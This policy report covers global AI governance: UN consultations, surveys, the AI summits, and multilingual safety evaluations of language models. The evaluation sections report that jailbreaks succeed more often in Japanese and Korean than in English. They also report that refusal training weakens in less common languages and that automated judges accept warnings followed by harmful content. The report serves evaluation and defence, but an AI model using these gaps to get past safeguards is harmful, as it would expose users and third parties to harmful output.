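A governance document contains only what its authors could agree to publish. Consultations, speeches and opinion surveys give a better picture of what governments and people want, and they cover many countries that had no part in writing the early documents. But they over-represent the groups that are easiest to reach, and which groups those are depends on the method.

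### The UN consultation

Before the UN Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, the UN collected views for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN announcement that IT-Online published. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. In about a third of the submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July.

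The UN invited governments, civil society, academics and technical experts to write in, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. This was easiest for organisations with policy staff. A rural clinic in Bangladesh that uses AI to read X-rays, for example, probably didn't write in. CCIA (2026), an American association of technology companies, asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the UN to adopt the principle, used in climate agreements, that richer states carry heavier obligations. The submissions therefore show the priorities of people who follow UN processes, and having more of them would not make them more representative of other people.

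Governments can have sent only a small part of the 1,500 submissions, since all 193 UN members writing separately would account for less than 13%. Some also wrote jointly. The EU and its member states planned a single submission, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*, so a simple count would give those 27 governments the same weight as one small island state.

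Governments that put capacity building first could also choose safety, because the UN's form let respondents pick up to four themes, as the Global Digital Justice Forum's answers show. The safety theme was also broad. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website groups "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" together, so a children's charity and a researcher worried about loss of human control could both have chosen it.

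The UN announcement ranks priorities by type of respondent and gives no ranking by region. The form did ask for a region (the OECD (2026) answered "Global"), so the submissions could support such a count. Without one, the difference between governments and other groups could really be a difference between regions. Suppose that 70% of all respondents from the Global South put capacity building first, and 30% of all those from richer countries did, whether or not they were governments. Suppose also that three-quarters of the government submissions came from the Global South, but only 35% of the others did. Then:

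governments putting capacity first = (0.75 × 70%) + (0.25 × 30%) = 60%

others putting capacity first = (0.35 × 70%) + (0.65 × 30%) = 44%

Overall, governments would rank capacity building first and other groups would not, even though they agreed completely within each region. The percentages are invented, but the assumption behind them is plausible because most UN members are developing countries and many lobbying organisations are based in rich ones.

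### Speeches at the General Assembly

At the close of the 2026 general debate, the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five in 2022. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that 194 speakers took part, and that more of them raised AI than climate change or human rights. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) cites an analysis that found 122 countries had mentioned AI, and another UN tally found that 135 leaders had. All three counts are well over half of the speakers.

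Much of the rise came in 2023, in the first debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Natorski reports that about 39 speeches mentioned AI that year. Different people made the counts, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the increase from five to about 39 in one year is probably due more to AI's sudden fame than to any change in who sat in AI forums.

Rahman gave no regional breakdown, but more than 70 of the 128 delegations that raised AI must have come from Africa, the Asia-Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean, because the UN's Western and Eastern European groups have only 52 members between them.

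*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects positions from 11 countries. Several asked for a part in making the rules for AI. Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every state should have the opportunity to shape them, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for the same for Africa. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund for capacity building. She and Lamola also linked AI to their countries' minerals, which give both governments something to bargain with.

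Developing countries disagreed about regulation. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's Javier Milei promised not to regulate in advance. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said that his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Journalists chose the 11 countries covered and left out Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, so the selection shows that opinions vary but not which is most common.

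On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI. It proposes testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards an international institution. Norway's government said that 22 leaders supported it at launch. The regions later supporters come from would be better evidence of demand for safety rules than the number of speeches that mention AI.

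### What surveys of the public cover

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. The UN Development Programme's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* (2025) describes a survey with about 1,000 respondents per country. The most recent large survey is the AI Monitor by the polling company Ipsos (2026). Google commissioned a separate Ipsos (2026) poll, which covered 21 countries.

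| Survey | Size | Method | Samples include | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 25 countries | Telephone, face-to-face and online | India, Indonesia | None of Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines or Vietnam |
| UNDP, 2025 | About 1,000 per country | Mostly telephone | Bangladesh, India, Indonesia | Misses people without a phone |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, March–April 2026 | 23,532 adults, 32 countries | Online | India, Indonesia | Indian sample is richer and more urban than the country |
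| Ipsos for Google, autumn 2025 | About 21,000 adults, 21 countries | Online | India | Misses people offline; paid for by an AI developer |

The Indian figures in the AI Monitor come from 1,000 online interviews with people in the top consumer class, according to Ipsos (2026). Market researchers place households in these classes by the main earner's education and the durable goods they own. The sample size hides how much this matters. For a random sample of 1,000, the usual margin of error is:

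1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about three percentage points either way

The margin of error covers only chance differences in who gets sampled. Interviewing 10,000 affluent Indians would cut it to about one point but would still leave out everyone else.

Regional findings can depend on very few countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), using the 2025 edition of the AI Monitor, calls Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic in the world. It cites Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, where more than 80% of respondents expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. The four do not include the Philippines or Vietnam, which together have more than 200 million people. The question is also a poor test of optimism, since people can dread the change they expect.

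Gallup may fill some of these gaps. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data yet exist on how people think about AI, and that Gallup's 2026 World Poll, with Microsoft as a partner, is asking about it in more than 140 countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2020 survey of people in 142 countries, which found large regional differences in awareness and trust. That survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a weak guide to current opinion.

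### What the public said

Pew found that 19% of people in India and 16% in South Korea were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half in the United States and Italy, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The American figure was 52% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). Low concern isn't limited to poorer countries, since South Korea is rich and has a large AI industry.

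Low awareness may explain part of India's figure, since people who have barely heard of AI have little reason to worry about it. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports from the same Pew survey that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France.

Concern will not necessarily rise as more Indians hear about AI. Within countries, Axios notes, highly educated people are more likely both to know about AI and to be excited about it, and heavy internet users are more enthusiastic too. Online surveys therefore probably overstate a country's enthusiasm for AI, especially where many people are offline. Even among the well-connected Indians whom Ipsos interviews, Stanford HAI found the sharpest rise in nervousness of any country surveyed between 2024 and 2025.

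Poll results on trust in AI regulators depend heavily on which countries the poll includes. Stanford HAI reports that across Pew's 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Nine of those countries belong to the EU (Pew Research Center, 2025), so people there were partly rating their own governments. The median also gives Greece and India equal weight, regardless of population. These figures are therefore weak evidence that people in the Global South prefer European regulation to American or Chinese regulation.

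Most of these questions cover how people feel about AI, and few cover what they would give up to govern it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, comes closer by asking respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. That question doesn't mention AI, but the answers are better evidence of support for international rules than a general wish for regulation is.

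### Who answers expert surveys

Many of the forecasts that politicians and journalists quote come from expert surveys, and the largest of these surveys recruit researchers through their publications. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied.

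This method gives regions that publish few AI papers little weight in the forecast. By Stanford HAI's count, sub-Saharan Africa produces about 0.8% of the world's AI papers. At that share, about 22 of the 2,778 respondents would have come from the region. The real number was probably lower, because leading conferences are more selective than the journals and workshops in Stanford's count, and travelling to them is expensive.

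The missing regions could affect the result. In an earlier survey, run by Grace and colleagues in 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in about 74. The survey had only 352 respondents, and the gap may have closed in the ten years since. But the gap was large enough for the headline forecast to depend on how many people from each region answered.

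The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, invites specialists from computer science, industry, economics and policy to answer questions repeatedly. Invitation can correct for the regional bias of samples drawn from publications if the organisers look for people in underrepresented regions, but it can repeat that bias if they begin with well-known names. The questions in both kinds of survey are mostly about what will happen and when, so the answers provide little information about what experts in Dhaka or Lagos think governments should do first.

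### Development and safety in the Global South

Diplomats and commentators often say that the Global South cares about development and not safety, and they are right about development for many governments. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of African AI policies, found a strong emphasis on development in every country it examined, including those with little digital capacity, such as Benin and Mauritania. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. Attention to safety was uneven and mostly concerned near-term risks. Even South Africa, whose tone the analysis calls cautious, rated only "medium" on safety.

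However, ministries write such strategies partly to attract investment, and according to the same analysis, optimism about AI isn't unique to Africa. Strategies from Europe or North America might also score high on development if rated the same way.

Governments and organisations in the Global South ask for AI safety measures. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for agreed "red lines" around uses of AI that threaten human rights or democracy. Costa Rica proposed shared incident reporting, comparable risk categories and tests in several languages before the UN Dialogue meets again in 2027, according to a United Nations transcript. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The South Centre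 calls AI "first and foremost a development issue", but the same statement also asks for developing countries to help set safety approaches and to gain the ability to test and verify AI systems themselves.

Most of these requests concern harm from systems already in use, and fewer concern loss of control over frontier AI. This differs from the priorities of the European governments that launched the September call. But wealth doesn't determine how seriously a government takes frontier risks, since US President Donald Trump told the same General Assembly that these risks were vastly overblown.

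Pakistan's position shows why safety and development can still conflict in negotiations. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", Jahangir and Hendrix report. The meeting was the council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government in Pakistan's position could support compulsory testing of frontier models and still vote against a plan that lets a few countries decide who may use them.

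## Tests of AI systems in underrepresented languages

Costa Rica's proposal for AI tests in several languages makes sense only if tests in English miss something, and Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) argue in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* that they miss a lot. The training and filters that make AI models refuse harmful requests can fail in less common languages. Anyone can translate a request into Thai, so people anywhere could exploit a weakness in that language. Evaluators outside Southeast Asia may also not know which harms matter there, or how the criminal groups that run scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos work.

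*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), a review of 2,024 studies, describes existing benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models) as focused mainly on languages with plenty of text online. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three Indian audits, all of which reported that commercial face- and speech-recognition services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

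### The safety institutes' joint test

The best controlled comparison of safeguards comes from the international network of AI safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Singapore led, with institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Testing ran up to February 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

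Staff translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, although some languages received only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (trying to get a model to break its own rules). A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An answer that wasn't a refusal could still be acceptable, for example if it offered a legal alternative. People fluent in each language then reviewed the answers, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed.

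On average across languages, reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The results don't identify which model was which. Acceptance rates in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of the English rate. On privacy, however, the English rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

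Jailbreaking produced the largest gaps. Attempts against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attempt succeeded in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. If the safeguards were equally strong in both languages, these cases would split roughly evenly. Assuming that the team ran all 251 jailbreaking prompts on both models, the success rate was about 14 percentage points higher in Korean ((98 − 29) ÷ 502).

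Small differences between languages are much less informative. On one set of 48 privacy questions, an automated judge rated a model's answers acceptable 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer. The institutes also based their results on a single run per language, after repeated runs in a few languages gave consistent results.

### What native speakers caught

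The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Similarly, the survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 judged non-English text fairly consistently but was biased compared with human judges in languages with little training data or non-Latin scripts.

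The full figures don't fit this explanation as well:

| Language | Institute that reviewed it | Judge and reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% |
| French | France | 8.3% |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% |
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less |
| Swahili | Kenya | 5% or less |

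Reviewers disagreed with the judge at least three times as often in Japanese as in Swahili, although Japanese has far more training text. Part of the difference may come from the reviewers. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds on a second reading, while a single person reviewed all the Farsi answers. The rates also seem to combine disagreement about whether an answer was acceptable with disagreement about whether it was a refusal. The French team agreed with the judge in 97% of cases on whether an answer was acceptable, but less often on whether it was a refusal. A high rate therefore doesn't show that the judge missed many unsafe answers.

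The Japanese team's counts do show this. On 400 prompts covering crime, privacy and intellectual property, reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, of which the judge had caught 41. They found 30 from the other model, of which the judge had caught 11. The judge never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted. Across both models:

failure rate according to the judge = (41 + 11) ÷ 800 = 6.5%

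failure rate according to reviewers = (81 + 30) ÷ 800 = 13.9%

Relying on the automated judge alone would have cut the apparent failure rate by more than half. The true gap could be wider, because reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them.

Across the ten languages, Vij and colleagues give one reason for disagreement as the most common: a model began with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway, and the judge often accepted the answer. Other errors depended more on the language:

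- **Farsi:** A model declined to reveal secret government information but then recommended messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers for passing it on. The judge accepted the answer.
- **Telugu:** Some answers were gibberish, and reviewers marked many irrelevant answers as harmless because they contained nothing dangerous. The models almost never admitted that they didn't understand the language.
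- **Swahili:** The judge recorded an answer that began with "Sorry, I can't" as not being a refusal.
- **Malay:** A translator had turned a request to forge handwriting into one to copy it, which sounds innocent, so the two languages were no longer testing the same thing.

The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and the two models rarely answered fully in Cantonese. Even a safe English reply to a Telugu question shows little about how safe the model is when it writes Telugu, and it is useless to someone who reads only Telugu.

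### How an average hides a gap

Developers often publish one failure rate for a whole test set, which can hide a large gap. Suppose that a model fails on 2% of English prompts and on 12% of prompts in another language, and that the other language makes up 5% of the test set. Then:

overall failure rate = (0.95 × 2%) + (0.05 × 12%) = 1.9% + 0.6% = 2.5%

The overall failure rate is 2.5%, only half a point above the English rate, even though the model fails six times as often in the smaller language. A developer that required a rate below 3% before release would approve the model. If an automated judge also missed half of the failures in the smaller language, as roughly happened in Japanese, the measured rate there would fall from 12% to 6%, and the overall rate would fall to 2.2%.

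Publishing a separate failure rate for each language helps only if each language has enough prompts. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the smaller language would have 50, with about six failures. The usual margin of error would be nine percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%. The institutes avoided much of this problem by giving most languages the same large set of prompts.

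Averages across kinds of harm can also mislead. In the joint test, French and English results differed by only about one point overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Translated prompts can only test for harms that the original prompts cover. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) looked for other harms through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. It worked with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises such tests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) counts the exercise among the largest public red-teaming efforts that outside testers have run on finished models.

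IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes tests for bias in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore to test the models. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online that December, when IMDA added Tamil to the languages tested. Participants used the models as ordinary users would, first in English and then in a regional language, and flagged answers they thought contained stereotypes. Annotators then decided whether each flagged answer was biased.

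The experts first chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries, starting from an American benchmark with nine categories. India's group put caste first, and five of the nine countries gave priority to stereotypes about regions within their own country. The benchmark has neither category. The Vietnamese group also noted that age bias in Vietnam is often against the young. These differences are good evidence that tests designed elsewhere leave out some harms. However, the American benchmark already includes physical appearance, which IMDA calls a category unique to South Korea.

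Annotators confirmed bias in 408 of the 829 answers flagged in English (49.2%) and in 927 of the 1,380 flagged in regional languages (67.2%). These percentages leave out answers that nobody flagged, so they are not failure rates. The 927 confirmed cases would mean a failure rate of about 9% if participants had asked 10,000 questions in regional languages, and about 31% if they had asked 3,000.

The gap between 49.2% and 67.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Staff working with IMDA graded the English answers, while a different annotator for each country graded the regional ones, and some graders may have been stricter than others. The prompts differed between models and languages, and many participants were probably better at drawing out stereotypes in their own language. IMDA treats the results as only indicative for similar reasons. There is firmer evidence that ordinary use can produce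 biased answers, since 86.1% of the confirmed cases took only one question.

Some problems were hard to spot without local knowledge. One model wrote a scene with three prisoners in Singapore and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. A reviewer who didn't recognise the names would see nothing wrong. In Thai, a model accepted an insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, although Thais often use the phrase for someone with skill and experience. Local reviewers could also be too strict. One model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. A reviewer flagged the answer, but IMDA thought it might be reasonable.

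Testing has since moved from chatbots to the applications and agents built on them. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA's Ramiah said safeguards that appear robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages, scripts or regional slang. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes have also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for fraud and data leaks in nine languages. These tests are closer to Ee and Kraprayoon's concern about scams, but they were mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to measure how safe the agents were.

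### Whether a seat would close the gap

Membership of the institutes' network affected which languages were in the joint test, because the institutes chose languages that their own staff spoke fluently. Kenya's institute reviewed Swahili, which is also spoken in Tanzania and Uganda, two countries outside the network. But a country didn't have to be a member for its language to be tested. Canada's institute reviewed Farsi and Telugu, although Iran and India were not founding members.

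Fluent speakers abroad are only a partial substitute for local reviewers. Canada's Cantonese reviewer judged answers by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts invalid, including one about a T. S. Eliot poem whose copyright has expired in Canada.

Singapore's challenge included institutions from China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, four countries that didn't help found the network. Governments can therefore gain some influence over what evaluators test without joining a formal forum. No institution from Pakistan or Bangladesh took part in the joint test or the 2024 challenge, and neither exercise covered Urdu or Bengali. The joint test also left out Indonesian, Tamil and Vietnamese, so it can't show how much weaker safeguards are in those languages.

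Japan's experience is the best reason to doubt that a seat in international forums leads to safer models. Japan was party to all seven of the initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted and helped lead the joint test, yet jailbreaking attempts against one model succeeded more than twice as often in Japanese as in English. Forums can ask for tests and publish the results, but developers decide whether to retrain their models. Researchers could better test the effect of representation by running the same prompts on later models and comparing languages whose countries had joined the network with similar languages whose countries had not. Even then, models might become safer in a language only because its speakers had become a larger market.

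## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A country's participation in a forum could change what governments promise one another, even if it does not make AI models safer. The AI summits allow a rough test because the host, guest list and final text changed each time. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in May 2024, France the third in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026. Between the first and fourth summits, the number of countries endorsing the final text more than tripled, and its warnings about catastrophic harm disappeared.

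### Who came and who signed

The host decides whom to invite, and Britain wanted its summit to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 28 countries and the EU. The countries included three from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), two from Latin America (Brazil and Chile), four from South and Southeast Asia (India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore), and China.

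South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit. On the first day, leaders of ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU agreed a declaration, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria joined only the ministerial statement.

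Brazil, China and Ireland backed the Bletchley text but are not listed as signatories of the Seoul ministers' statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted 28 countries at Seoul, one more than signed the statement, so at least one government probably attended without signing. The list of signatories doesn't show whether a missing country declined to sign or did not attend.

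The United States and Britain publicly declined to sign the Paris summit's statement. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, including China, the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. A British spokesperson told Reuters that the country would join only initiatives "in the UK's national interest", and officials also complained that the text did too little on global governance. The United States gave no immediate reason, but Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, according to China Daily.

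The New Delhi summit's declaration had the longest list of endorsers of any in the series. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements at the close. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published has 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration.

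This table sorts the countries on three of the official lists by UN regional group. It leaves out New Zealand's late endorsement of the Bletchley text in October 2024.

| UN regional group | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 | Share of the group that endorsed New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 12 | 22% |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 8 | 24 | 44% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 13 | 39% |
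| Eastern Europe | 1 | 1 | 16 | 70% |
| Western Europe and Others | 13 | 13 | 25 | 86% |
| Total | 28 | 27 | 90 | 47% |

The number of endorsing countries from Africa, the Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean rose from 14 at Bletchley to 49 at New Delhi. Their share of all endorsing countries rose only from 50% to 54%, because nearly all of Europe joined too. The endorsing countries at New Delhi included 86% of the Western group but only 22% of the African group.

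Of the five most populous countries that were party to none of the seven initiatives in the UN advisory body's count, Bangladesh and Ethiopia endorsed the New Delhi text, while Pakistan, Vietnam and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. Malaysia, South Africa and Thailand did not endorse it either, although Thailand had signed in Paris. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only countries that backed the Bletchley text but not the New Delhi one. India may not have invited some of these governments, and others may have attended without endorsing the text.

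### What the four texts promised

None of the four texts is binding, but they can be compared on severe risks, access to AI, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity.

| Summit | Severe risks | Access to AI | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; promise to build shared evidence and risk-based policies | Benefits "for all", in general terms | Welcome for policies that could help developing countries |
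| Seoul (ministers) | Plan to define thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Easier access for small companies, universities and individuals | Commitment to AI education; recognition that joint research with developing countries is needed |
| Paris | Praise for the two earlier summits; promise of further work on information integrity and transparency | A stated priority | Actions to narrow digital divides |
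| New Delhi | Importance of understanding "potential security aspects" | The first theme, with a voluntary charter | Voluntary guides on retraining and workforce development |

Governments were most specific about severe risks at the Seoul summit. Ministers there hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit. A threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system would be too dangerous without safeguards. The ministers gave two examples of such abilities: helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission.

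The signatories in Paris did not follow this up in their statement's paragraph on trust and safety (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to information integrity. They also looked ahead to AI meetings in Rwanda, Thailand and China.

The New Delhi declaration departs further from the Bletchley text. The word "risk" appears about 20 times each in the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, but "risk", "safety" and "human rights" do not appear in the New Delhi text. In it, governments endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" for security and promised to respect national sovereignty.

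The summits only partly support the prediction by opponents of open membership that human rights would drop out of texts as more governments joined. China backed the Bletchley text, which refers to human rights three times, so China's presence alone can't explain their omission from the New Delhi text. Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar endorsed the New Delhi text but not the Bletchley one, and their support may have been easier to win without such language. The same could be true of the American government, which has its own objections to international rules.

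The verbs in the texts also became weaker. At Bletchley, governments "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks. At Seoul, they "plan" to identify thresholds. In New Delhi, they mostly "take note of" voluntary projects, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The wording weakened on access and capacity as much as on safety. Most of the New Delhi text addressed developing countries' concerns, but its signatories did not promise money, computing power or a date for delivering either.

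### Whether wider hosting weakened the focus on safety

The South Centre argued in a May 2026 policy brief that New Delhi showed how to put the needs of developing and least developed countries at the heart of the agenda, after earlier high-level meetings had often marginalised those needs. The summit series can also be read as having given up advanced AI, the one subject that no other forum covered. Velasco and colleagues had argued before the Paris summit for keeping the focus on advanced AI for that reason. They also noted that Britain and South Korea had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts might lack.

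Both readings describe the New Delhi text accurately, but there are three reasons to doubt that safety disappeared *because* poorer countries gained a larger role in the series.

The first is timing. France, a wealthy European country, hosted the summit where the thresholds lost prominence. According to Chesterman, the shift from "AI Safety" to "AI Action" happened at that meeting, which many attendees described as closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

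The Seoul statement is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the presence of poorer countries pushes out safety. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Chile and Mexico all signed it, and it was the strongest text on severe risks. It also covered training and joint research with developing countries, so one statement could address both subjects. If the claim were true, the presence of poorer countries should have had some effect in a group where they were already numerous.

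The governments that refused to sign in Paris were rich. The United States had supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts, rejected the Paris one and then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which placed the lightest demands on AI companies. Since Kratsios welcomed the move away from safety, the New Delhi wording may reflect what Washington would accept as much as what developing countries wanted.

But the timing argument is weakened by the fact that India co-chaired the Paris summit with France, and an Indian official jointly led its working group on AI governance. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It deliberately covered a broad range of subjects, from technical standards to public policy, with safety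 as one among several. India may therefore have helped to widen the agenda a year before it hosted.

The change of government in Washington cannot explain the broad agenda, which came first. The working group met for seven months before the February 2025 summit, so it must have started by July 2024, before Donald Trump won the election that November. American opposition probably did affect who signed in Paris and how cautious the New Delhi text was.

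Four summits are too few to separate these causes, since the host, the number of guests and the politics of AI often changed together. They do show that hosting in the Global South did not start the move away from safety. A larger guest list may still have made the move harder to reverse, because ninety governments can agree more easily on a charter for sharing AI tools than on when a model is too dangerous to release.

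### What New Delhi produced

The declaration came with a set of voluntary projects, most of them meant for countries with few AI resources:

- **Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI:** a framework for wider access to basic AI resources
- **Global AI Impact Commons:** a platform for copying successful uses of AI from other countries
- **Trusted AI Commons:** a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice
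- **Guidance:** principles and playbooks on retraining workers, energy-efficient AI and infrastructure

The summit also launched a network of scientific institutions. A health ministry in Nepal could use the Impact Commons to learn how another country screens X-rays with AI and the Trusted AI Commons to find a way to test the software, but it would still have to pay for the computers and staff.

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. The second promise responds directly to the gaps that Singapore and the safety institutes had found, and is the clearest case of a Global South concern reaching the developers of frontier models.

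According to the South Centre, companies are to report progress through existing channels such as the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework. The India summit therefore relies partly on a G7 mechanism to check its results. At Seoul, by contrast, companies had agreed to present their plans for managing risk by the Paris summit.

The money announced in New Delhi was mostly investment. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". At the summit, Guterres repeated a UN proposal for a $3 billion fund to give every country a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. The governments did not include the proposal in their declaration.

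Documented follow-up by late 2026 is modest. Four more endorsements arrived by March, and Switzerland has said that its own summit will build on New Delhi. Company reports with test results by language, or a list of systems that governments had adopted through the Impact Commons, would be better evidence of follow-up. The New Delhi summit had "over half a million participants", by the South Centre's count, and clearly drew attention to AI in India, but attendance is weak evidence that a ministry in Ethiopia, for example, gained anything from it.

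### Geneva and the future guest list

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back-to-back with the UN's AI for Good meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028. Europe and Asia will then have hosted three summits each, and Africa and Latin America none.

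Velasco and colleagues proposed a more formal way to choose hosts. Only members of Track 1 could bid to host or vote on the bids. They would vote two years ahead, and hosting would rotate among regions where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together. The rotation would skip Africa and Latin America until Track 1 admitted countries from those regions.

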